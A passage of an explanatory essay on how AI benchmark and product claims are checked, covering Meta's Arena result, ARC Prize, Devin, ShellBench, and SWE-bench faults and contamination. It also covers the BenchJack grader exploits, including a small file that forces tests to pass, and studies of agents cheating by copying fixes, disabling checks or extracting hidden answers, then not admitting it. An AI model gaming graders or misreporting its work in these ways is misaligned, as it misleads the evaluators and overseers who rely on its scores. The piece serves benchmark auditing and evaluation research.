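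Meta's case is harder to excuse. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised its second place on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies to the same question. The model that placed second was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta used that phrase in its announcement, but few readers would have understood that the downloadable model was a different one. When the Arena added the public version, it ranked around 32nd. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged the results, according to TNW.

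The Arena was free to rank whatever model Meta submitted, and its ranking was probably accurate for that model. Outsiders caught the substitution because they could download the released model and test it themselves. ARC Prize and Epoch AI caught the discrepancies with o3 by repeating their tests after its release.

### ARC Prize Verified

In November 2025 ARC Prize started the ARC Prize Verified program because companies were advertising scores measured in different ways on different tasks. A score counts as verified only if ARC Prize has run the test on hidden tasks.

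ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* covers much of what an outsider needs to check a result. ARC Prize publishes the harness code and the model settings, reports the cost at retail prices, and posts replays of the games. It labels Standard and Provider Adapter results separately. Web search stays off because it could leak the hidden games. ARC Prize publishes its results within 30 days of a new model's release, and sponsors can't delay them. It watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games over time.

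Outsiders can also submit their own systems if the full code is public and a run takes less than 12 hours and costs no more than $10,000. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other, which rules out a harness that merely memorized the public games.

ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies whose models it tests, including five that signed up as sponsors when the program began. It discloses the donors, gives them no access to hidden tasks, and requires staff with an interest in a company to stay out of decisions about it. Three academics review the policy, but not individual results. These protections are sensible, but ARC Prize gave stronger evidence of its independence by publishing the 62.7% score on the day of OpenAI's launch.

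ARC Prize's policy limits any run on the semi-private games to $10,000, but each of the 12 Astra runs cost more than $17,000, and ARC Prize has not explained the exception. It bases each score on a single run, which is understandable at these prices but leaves unknown how much scores vary by chance. The policy also allows ARC Prize to test a model before its release, as it did with o3, and does not require it to test the released version again.

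## Devin, announced as the first AI software engineer

Unlike an ARC-AGI-3 game, a programmer's job often starts without a definite goal. On March 12, 2024, the startup Cognition introduced Devin, an agent it said could do such work. At first, only people Cognition admitted from a waiting list could use Devin, so most outsiders had to judge it by what the company published.

In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), made two claims that outsiders could at least partly check. The first was that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, while the best earlier system had managed 1.96%, or 4.80% when the testers told it which files to edit. The second was that Cognition had given Devin real jobs on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers, "and it could do those too". Cognition (2024) also wrote on X that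 Devin "has even completed real jobs on Upwork".

### An agent against models that could not run code

Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after the launch, states that Devin attempted 570 of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks, with up to 45 minutes for each, and resolved 79. Cognition had deleted each project's later history so that Devin could not look up the actual fix. It also inspected the successful runs to check that Devin had not found the answer online.

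The earlier systems, such as Claude 2, had to write a patch from files chosen for them and could not open other files, run the code or read error messages. Devin could do all three and then try again. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue included a suggested fix that used a variable before it had been given a value. Devin copied the mistake into its patch, ran a test, saw the errors and corrected them. A model that could not run code would have submitted the first version.

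Cognition acknowledged that neither of the older figures was "strictly comparable" with Devin's, and it used the higher one in its chart. This might not matter to a customer, who buys the whole agent, but the comparison could not show that Devin's abilities came from Cognition's "advances in long-term reasoning and planning", as Wu had claimed. To test that claim, someone would have to put an ordinary model in a similar loop and see how much of the gain remained.

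In early April 2024, about three weeks after Devin's announcement, a Princeton team that included creators of SWE-bench released SWE-agent, an open-source harness that lets a model search files, edit them and run code. With OpenAI's GPT-4, it resolved a little over 12% of the full benchmark. Devin's 79 successes in 570 tasks are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 11% to 17%, so these results don't establish which agent was better. Since anyone could pay to use GPT-4, most of Devin's lead over the older systems probably came from letting a model search, edit and run code repeatedly.

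Two other figures from Cognition give weaker support for the same conclusion. Of Devin's successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes, which Cognition read as a sign that retrying helps. Cognition gave no times for the failed runs, which may have taken just as long. When Cognition let Devin see the final tests, which gave it a reliable way to tell when it was wrong, its success rate on a sample of 100 tasks rose to 23%.

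The score itself was sound by the standards of the time. Cognition published its scoring code and Devin's patches, so others could regrade the patches, although they could not run Devin. The score was a record and an early demonstration that agents could repair real software, but Devin still failed at 86% of the repairs it attempted.

### What happened in the Upwork video

Far more people saw the videos than read the technical report. One video shows Devin working on a freelance job. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* identifies it as "Devin's Upwork Side Hustle". In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, published a detailed analysis of the video.

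Brown began with what the client had asked for. 80.lv's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reproduces the client's advertisement. The client wanted to use image-recognition models for finding road damage, which were in a particular repository (a shared folder of code). The advertisement asked the freelancer for "detailed instructions on how to do it in an EC2 instance in AWS", meaning on a computer rented from Amazon. Cognition gave Devin only the sentence about using the models and told it to "figure it out".

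Devin therefore ran the models itself and compiled a report on the results. That takes some skill, but the report was the wrong thing to deliver to this client. The client, who goes by Felipe, later posted a video about Devin's mistakes.

Brown also found that the job needed almost no programming. The repository came with a page of instructions, and its commands still worked after a change to one line. Devin apparently overlooked the instructions and wrote its own code, and a long plan with ticked boxes made the job look complicated. Still, the job wasn't trivial for everyone. According to 80.lv, Felipe had tried to get the software running but failed because of incompatible versions.

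In the video, Devin finds and fixes errors in several files that it had evidently written itself during the job. A viewer would naturally assume that the errors were the client's, but Brown looked for the files in the repository and they were not there. Brown thought no human would make some of these mistakes. One of Devin's commands took the first five lines of a file and then the last five of those five, which does nothing useful.

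Devin succeeded on the scikit-learn task by correcting its own mistakes, which is a normal part of programming. The video is fair evidence that Devin could recover from its own errors. The SWE-bench score is a better guide to whether it could debug other people's code, since the video provides no evidence of that.

The video also makes the work look quick. Brown did what the client had asked for in about half an hour. According to prog.world's *Devin AI*, the times visible in Devin's chat window run from 15:24 to 21:41, a little over six hours. In other summaries of Brown's analysis, the job continues into the next day. These times are a poor measure of Devin's speed because they include any time it spent waiting for a person to reply, and a slow agent can still be worth having if it works unattended.

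Brown's accusation of lying concerned the video's description, which invited people to watch Devin get paid for doing work. In the video, nobody pays Devin and no client accepts its work. Tangermann's *The "First AI Software Engineer" Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* quotes Brown calling the footage itself "kind of impressive". Some retellings lost this distinction, and prog.world reported that users were calling the promotional examples fakes. Nothing in Brown's analysis suggests that Cognition staged the footage or hid a human worker behind it, as Nate allegedly did. Cognition showed a real agent doing a different job from the one advertised and described the result as paid work.

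Cognition does not appear to have answered. Its blog lists nine posts from 2024, mostly product updates, and none is about the Upwork video. Devin may have completed other jobs on Upwork, since the company wrote of "jobs" in the plural, but the launch post showed only the one in the video.

### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

Cognition opened Devin to the public on December 10, 2024, at $500 a month, and outsiders could then give it their own work. The best-known report, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025), came a month later from Answer.AI, a small research laboratory. It describes all 20 tasks the team tried.

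| Kind of task | Successes | Failures | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Devin succeeded at the first task, in which one of the testers asked it to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation of both services, then explained which menus and buttons the tester had to click to give it access. About an hour later it sent a link to a correctly formatted spreadsheet. The task required only a few minutes of human attention.

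In a later task, a tester wanted to run several applications in a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service, so that they could share a database. Railway does not support this, but Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features that the service does not have. The team classed the result as inconclusive because the request was impossible. A stricter grader might have counted it as a failure, since a competent engineer would have discovered the problem and reported it. The team also counted Devin's research on a chat bot as a success, although some of the code was wrong, because the tester only wanted a general idea of how to build one.

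Three successes in 20 is 15%. If the tasks were a random sample from a larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate on that set would be about 5% to 36%. TweakTown's headline figure of 85% failures counts the three inconclusive tasks as failures.

Cognition's own SWE-bench score of 13.86% lies well inside that range, though the match may be a coincidence because the two figures come from different tasks and different versions of Devin. Still, the score was reason to expect that Devin would fail most of the time, so Answer.AI's results conflict much more with the title "AI software engineer" than with the benchmark.

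The tasks were what one team needed that month rather than a random sample, and the team relied on unusual tools. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, which are much less common than the software in SWE-bench. Husain wrote that Devin struggled with the laboratory's tools despite plenty of documentation, and that Cursor, an AI code editor in which the programmer guides each step, had not had the same trouble.

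The test had no control group, and that remark is the closest substitute. Nobody gave the same 20 requests to another agent, or to a freelancer who had never seen nbdev. The team finished one failed task with Cursor, and one tester wrote a feature by hand in about 90 minutes after several hours with Devin. This shows that those two tasks were possible, but the comparison with Devin is limited because the testers had already watched it go wrong and knew the problem better by then.

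Husain and colleagues were most bothered that they could not predict which tasks would work. All three successes in the table came from the 11 tasks that did not start from existing code, but this is weak evidence of a pattern, because three successes scattered at random would all land among those 11 about one time in seven. With so few successes, the test could have revealed only the most extreme pattern.

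Despite these faults, the report was more useful to a prospective customer than Cognition's video because it included the failures. A reader could look through the list for work like their own.

### Devin after two more years

The Answer.AI result is nearly two years old and is no guide to what Devin can do today. On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition used Devin to factor an 862-bit number from the RSA challenge, a list of numbers that cryptographers published to test how hard it is to break a common kind of encryption. The public record had been 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit number 16 days later. Both agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

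Anyone can check such a result by multiplying the two factors, without access to Devin or trust in Cognition. But this only proves that somebody found the factors. The transcript is needed to determine how much of the work Devin did and how often Lu had to correct it. A record also comes from a single project with an expert in charge, so it doesn't provide a new success rate for ordinary requests to replace the 15%.

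### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, avoids several weaknesses of the Answer.AI test, although it covers personal errands instead of software engineering and did not test Devin. It started from more than 10 million requests that people had made to AI assistants and agreed to share for research. Software grouped similar requests, and a language model turned 233 of the largest groups into short scenarios. Developers then built tasks from these scenarios, each with realistic user files, including old versions and the occasional phishing email. Two people checked each set of files, and two senior reviewers had to accept the finished task. In the 100 resulting tasks, the typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files.

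Twelve models attempted every task in up to five harnesses and at three levels of reasoning effort, with three runs per combination, for a total of 53,100 runs. Answer.AI tried 20 tasks. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement, and many of the requirements concern safety, such as keeping private information out of an email.

| Model | Attempts passed | Attempts that broke a safety requirement | Estimated cost per attempt |
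|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | $0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% | $0.19 |

Astra, the leading model, passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three runs, but only 48.8% all three times. Koc (2026) points out in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that some of this inconsistency may come from the grading, because the grader judged each run only once.

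The overall 38% failure rate gives minor and serious failures the same weight. One task asks for a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. The saved listing for one candidate is out of date, and another has two branches that are easy to confuse. The agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. The user had also asked which files settled the budget and the timing, and 331 answers failed on that point alone. Those answers broke an instruction, but most would have satisfied someone who just wanted dinner. On a task about freight bills, by contrast, 40% of attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

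The grading also warrants some caution. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the three leading models, judged 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. It agreed with human graders on about 90% of 278 individual requirements, which is decent, but a typical task has seven or eight requirements, and one wrong verdict can change the result. When Koc and colleagues had Sol judge 40 unchanged answers repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Given these problems, the 1.1-point gap between the top three models means very little. Koc and colleagues also give no score for human assistants, so it is unclear how many people would meet every requirement.

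The choice of harness made surprisingly little difference, given how much it mattered on ARC-AGI-3. Average scores for the five harnesses ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%. This is most likely because all five are finished products, whereas ARC Prize's Standard harness withholds a model's earlier reasoning. Despite the similar averages, some combinations of model and harness worked badly. Sol scored 53.2% in Claude Code and at least 62.6% in each of the other four.

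OpenClaw, which six of the paper's authors help maintain, ranked first among the harnesses. It led the runner-up by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too little to be a reason for choosing it. When Koc and colleagues rescored the answers without the requirements to name sources and avoid stale information, Codex moved from fourth place to first.

Koc and colleagues have chosen 20 of the tasks for public release, and a team at Google's Kaggle has run those independently to help verify the early results. The 10 million original requests must stay private because of what users may have typed into them. Outsiders will be able to check how an agent did on a released task, but not whether the 100 tasks are a fair sample of what people ask for.

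## Benchmark scores that do not measure the task

ShellBench's grader, a language model, sometimes both passed and failed the same answer. SWE-bench, on which Devin scored 13.86%, avoids this by running tests on the agent's code. Tests are more consistent than a language model, but they can still be wrong, and an agent can pass them without working out the repair itself. SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench, had both problems. OpenAI helped create it in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later.

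### From screening to retirement

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because the original SWE-bench could underrate models. Some tests rejected correct repairs, some task descriptions were too vague, and some tests failed because of how the test environment was set up. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI later estimated that 5–10% of these still had errors.

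In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely hard or impossible to pass, even for someone who could do the repair.

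In 49 of those tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. For example, one task was based on a change that fixed three issues in an algebra library. The task described only one of the issues, but the tests covered all three.

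The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so faulty ones were probably overrepresented. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. That is still well above Epoch AI's estimate, and it may be too low because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The audit mainly found tests that fail correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of benchmark security, gets this backwards, saying that the flawed tests could pass incorrect solutions. Some of Verified's tests do have that problem. According to research that Zhu and colleagues cite, agents could pass 5.2% of its tasks without a correct patch.

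If all 82 faulty tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes.

To gauge the extent of the contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details they were unlikely to have guessed. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced parts of the description and the fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. The examples leave little doubt that the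 models had trained on some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a similarly built benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a human reviewer counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers counted 249. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

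That score amounts to 587 passes, which is suspiciously high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests weak enough to accept an incomplete repair, but the engineers named weak tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. On the others, the model presumably guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the repair or found it somewhere.

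### Answers left in the project's history

An agent tested on SWE-bench could sometimes find the official repair on its own computer. The benchmark's projects use Git, which keeps every saved version of the code. To set up a task, testers rewind a project to the moment before a repair. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that rewinding does not delete the later versions, so the repair stays on the computer unless someone removes it.

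IQuestLab announced that its open coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Wang and colleagues, the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. AiCybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* reports that IQuestLab had used an outdated test environment in which the projects' later changes were still available. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

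IQuest-Coder copied answers in about a quarter of its 407 passes, or roughly 100 tasks, but the correction removed only 26 passes. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without copying. The original score was invalid, but subtracting every pass with a copied answer would have given about 61%, which is much too low.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

SWE-bench's tests check how the code behaves. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the program. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI agents, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 AI patches as if they were new submissions. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests.

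The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than when judged by the tests. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the patches that passed the tests.

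Maintainers rejected some patches for style, but others because they broke something else or failed to fix the issue. The gap hardly changed when METR also counted patches that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable.

The agents were at a disadvantage because they got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and it does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The study is good evidence against reading a score of 80% as "80% of issues dealt with", but only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval is growing. METR estimated that approval was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, well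 within the margin of error.

One of METR's side results seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, most likely because the two groups counted different things. METR's maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of its hard tasks. Its engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct patch, while METR's maintainers judged whether the tests had actually rejected one. A faulty test also rejects many incorrect patches. The projects differed too, and METR's three do not include the ones from which OpenAI took its two examples of faulty tests.

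### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and used their findings to write a checklist covering task validity, outcome validity and reporting.

To keep tasks valid, developers should remove everything left over from the previous task, keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them, and supply a program that solves each task to prove the task can be solved. They should also investigate odd results, such as agents failing only the easy tasks, some of which may be impossible, or succeeding only on the hard ones, where they may have found a shortcut.

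The checks on outcome validity depend on the kind of answer. A grader that searches a reply for the right phrase has to reject replies that negate the phrase or list every possible answer. If the task is to change a database, the grader should also check that no other entries changed. If the grader is a language model, developers should measure how often its grades match those of people and how consistent they are when it grades the same answer again.

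An empty response passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. It leaves the booking unchanged, as a correct refusal does, so a grader that checks only the booking gives both the same score. Running a do-nothing program on the benchmark before release would have exposed the problem with very little effort.

Zhu and colleagues then scored ten benchmarks against the checklist and ran experiments to measure the faults. An agent could get 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without finishing any of them. KernelBench, which tests the code agents write for graphics chips, overstated the share that was correct by 31 percentage points because its random test inputs missed many errors. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced its overestimate by 33 points.

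The SWE-Lancer figure is the score a cheating agent could get, whereas KernelBench's 31 points are an error in the scores of agents that may not have been trying to cheat. People often confuse these two kinds of finding. The most widely reported audit of 2026 contained only the first kind.

### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that it had built an AI agent to exploit eight major benchmarks. The agent did not solve a single task, yet it scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of the benchmarks, according to Buntz (2026) in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*. It scored about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer.

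The following month, Wang and colleagues, who include the same team, published an audit of ten benchmarks with a tool called BenchJack. The tool guides a coding agent through three stages:

1. The agent sets up the benchmark and maps how it works, including every point where the grader handles something that an agent under test could have altered.
2. It searches the benchmark's code for eight known kinds of flaw.
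3. It writes an exploit, runs it, and improves it until it passes as many tasks as possible.

The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal test. BenchJack still got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are too varied for one exploit to work on all of them. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total. Most affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to make the whole score worthless.

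In eight of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was poor separation between agent and grader. In some, the agent and grader share an environment, so the agent can tamper with the grading. In others, the grader runs code that the agent wrote, or accepts results that the agent could have changed. SWE-bench Verified's grader restores the original test files before running them, but leaves other files that the agent has added. A nine-line file added this way can change every reported test result to a pass.

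The other two benchmarks, WebArena and MLE-Bench, left answers where the agent could find them. WebArena is supposed to test whether an agent can use websites, but an agent could get the answers without visiting any. Both benchmarks also had weak checks, such as a grader that looks for a keyword or measures something easier than the task. If the grader is a language model, an agent may also be able to manipulate it by hiding instructions in the answer.

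These findings do not show that any company's published score is false. BenchJack is instructed to break a benchmark and studies its code in advance, while a model under test normally receives only a task. Determining whether agents have exploited a flaw requires reading transcripts of real runs.

### How often agents cheat in real runs

The US testing center CAISI used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that cheating accounted for few of the successes. Agents working on SWE-bench Verified occasionally looked up newer versions of the code or disabled checks. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, agents crashed a server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the intended weakness. The search can miss cases, so the reported rates are minimums.

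Others have found much higher rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder reports that all five cheated in some runs without any prompting. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* covers tasks that take people eight hours or more. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use tools, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to see whether agents take them. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, the AI code editor company. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which runs had passed.

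| Source | Test | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | SWE-bench Verified | Runs that succeeded by cheating, out of all runs | At least 0.1% by finding the solution, 0.2% by gaming the grader |
| Hamin and Edelman | CVE-Bench, internal version | Same | At least 4.8% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Tasks with tools | Exploits | 0% to 13.9%, by model |
| The Decoder, on AISI | Cybersecurity tasks | Runs with cheating | 7.8% to 14.1%, by model |
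| METR | Tasks of eight hours or more | Successful runs that involved cheating | At least 16% |
| *BAITBENCH* | Machine learning with planted shortcuts | Final solutions judged to be hacks | 20.8% to 76.1%, by model |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8's successes that copied a known fix | 63% |

There is no single cheating rate for AI agents because the testers counted different things and their agents had different opportunities to cheat. An agent can't look up a fix that isn't online, and doesn't need to if the task is easy. Cursor also saw more cheating attempts when it told agents to keep working without stopping.

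The same model can behave very differently on different tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate on *BAITBENCH*, 76.1%, but Cursor found that blocking access to known fixes lowered its SWE-bench Pro score by less than one point. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted exploits in 21 text games, likewise found that a model's hacking in one setting did not predict what it would do in another.

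Opus 4.8's behavior is more puzzling because it differed between two studies. In Cursor's study, Opus 4.8 found the accepted repair on the public web in 57% of runs and in the project's history in 9%. Gui gave it 20 hard tasks from large projects such as Linux, three times each, with no network access and all later history deleted. Nearly all of the other models, which came from Chinese developers, still searched for the answer. In one run, DeepSeek reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark whose creators might have left the fix behind, then searched the stored history and the rest of the disk. Opus 4.8 did nothing that Gui counted as cheating, apart from one search that was a normal part of the task.

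Gui's conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have the problem goes too far. Most of the copying in Cursor's study came from the web, and Gui's agents had no web access. A model that copies an answer it can easily find, but does not scour the disk for one, would produce both results. The two studies also gave their agents different instructions, and Gui's agents could only read code and propose a plan.

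Cursor then repeated its tests with the history removed and the internet blocked, except for downloads of standard software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0%, so it is hard to dismiss the results as an attack on a competitor. Opus 4.8 lost only about 103 tasks, though it had copied the fix for about 400, so it could evidently do most of those repairs itself, as could IQuest-Coder. Part of the drop may also come from losing legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

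Companies publish these scores as evidence that a model can fix bugs nobody has fixed before. A copied repair does not support that claim, whether or not the model did anything wrong. Looking up a repair may not be cheating, since a programmer who finds that someone has already fixed a bug should use the fix. AISI found that models often described their cheating as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules.

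### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a score almost meaningless. METR (2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

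| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have done the tasks honestly, and IQuest-Coder and Opus 4.8 both show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Counting them as successes credits Sol with work it did not do. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had the right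 to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

The better remedy is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, as IQuestLab and Cursor did.

### Repairs and what they leave open

The easiest repair is to remove a project's later history. SWE-bench's maintainers have done this, but copies of the old version remain in use, and Cursor had one. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar repair that also blocks GitHub, and warns that the official copies of Pro in one widely used testing system may still leave the answers accessible. Two companies can therefore report scores on the same benchmark when only one of them has blocked the answers. Hamin and Edelman recommend that each benchmark have standard rules on what agents may use, and that testers include those rules in the agents' instructions.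 Rules alone are not enough, since a prompt about valid methods lowered hacking on *BAITBENCH* by only about six percentage points.

Flaws in the grader are harder to repair. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, and almost all of the original exploits failed when rerun. But when BenchJack searched for new exploits, only four of the patched benchmarks had improved by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, were still easy to exploit. Similarly, KataGo's developers trained it against one attack, and it lost to a variation. Developers have to redesign any benchmark in which the agent and the grader share an environment.

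The four better-designed benchmarks went through three rounds of attack and repair. By the end, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. This shows only that BenchJack found no further exploit on those two, though Wang and colleagues call them unhackable. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same flaws.

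Fresh, secret tasks, such as ARC Prize's hidden games, keep agents from relying on remembered or looked-up answers, and OpenAI wants experts to write more benchmarks privately. But secrecy doesn't fix bad tests, and it makes them harder to find. Outsiders can check OpenAI's example of the missing function name because the task is public. They would have to trust that a private benchmark is sound, which is a particular concern if the company that wrote it also sells the model.

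Reviewing transcripts works on both public and private tasks. It can reveal that an agent opened the answer, but not always that it remembered one. Testers also have to decide whether a remembered answer is legitimate. Gui treats a repair recalled from training as honest work, while OpenAI treats it as contamination. Asking the model what it did does not replace reading the transcript. When AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time.

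Kapoor and colleagues set up the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to make these checks routine. They run models from different companies through shared testing software and report the cost along with the score. A comparison like OpenAI's 99.9% against 7.8% would be much harder to make by accident there, because the conditions appear beside the result. The team also inspects the transcripts for cheating and for faults in its own harnesses.

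Standard runs also have limits. A shared harness may suit one company's models better than another's, as ARC Prize's Standard harness did. And if the benchmark contains a bad test, every model on the leaderboard is still scored on it.

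## A web browser and a C compiler written by teams of agents

When a developer publishes the software its agents wrote, outsiders can build and try it instead of relying on a benchmark score. In January 2026 Cursor presented a web browser written by a swarm of agents. In February Anthropic presented a compiler, also written by agents, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Both companies put the code and its history on GitHub, and outsiders found faults in both programs within days.

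### "It kind of works"

Cursor's browser, FastRender, came out of research on getting many agents to work together. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin, an engineer at Cursor, describes how the first arrangement failed. The agents had equal status and claimed tasks through a shared file, but twenty of them achieved about as much as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. They also avoided the hard tasks. Lin then divided the agents into planners, which study the code and create tasks, workers, which carry out one task each, and a judge, which decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue.

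To test this arrangement, Lin set the agents to build a web browser "from scratch". They ran for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code. The blog post, published on January 14, shows the browser in a short video. Lin did not say in the post whether or how other people could run the browser.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, went further on X. He wrote, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor," as reproduced in a Hacker News discussion that begins with a comment by pavlov. He said the browser had more than three million lines of code and called its rendering engine, which turns a page's code into a picture, "from-scratch". He added "It kind of works!" and conceded that it was very far from matching the engines behind Safari and Chrome, but wrote that "simple websites render quickly and largely correctly". *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman,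 2026) reports that the post drew over six million views.

### A hundred versions that would not build

Two days after the announcement, the pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes tried to compile the code and got 34 errors. None of the last 100 commits (saved changes to the code) compiled cleanly either, according to *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026), and Cursor had not named a version that worked. embedding-shapes proposed that, at a minimum, the code behind such an announcement should compile and the browser should be able to display a trivial page.

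That was a fair test, and the published code failed it. But embedding-shapes also suspected, probably wrongly, that the browser had never built. The project had nearly 30,000 commits by the following week, and at their busiest the agents made thousands an hour, so they could make 100 commits in a few minutes. Another commenter on Hacker News reported that some earlier versions did compile.

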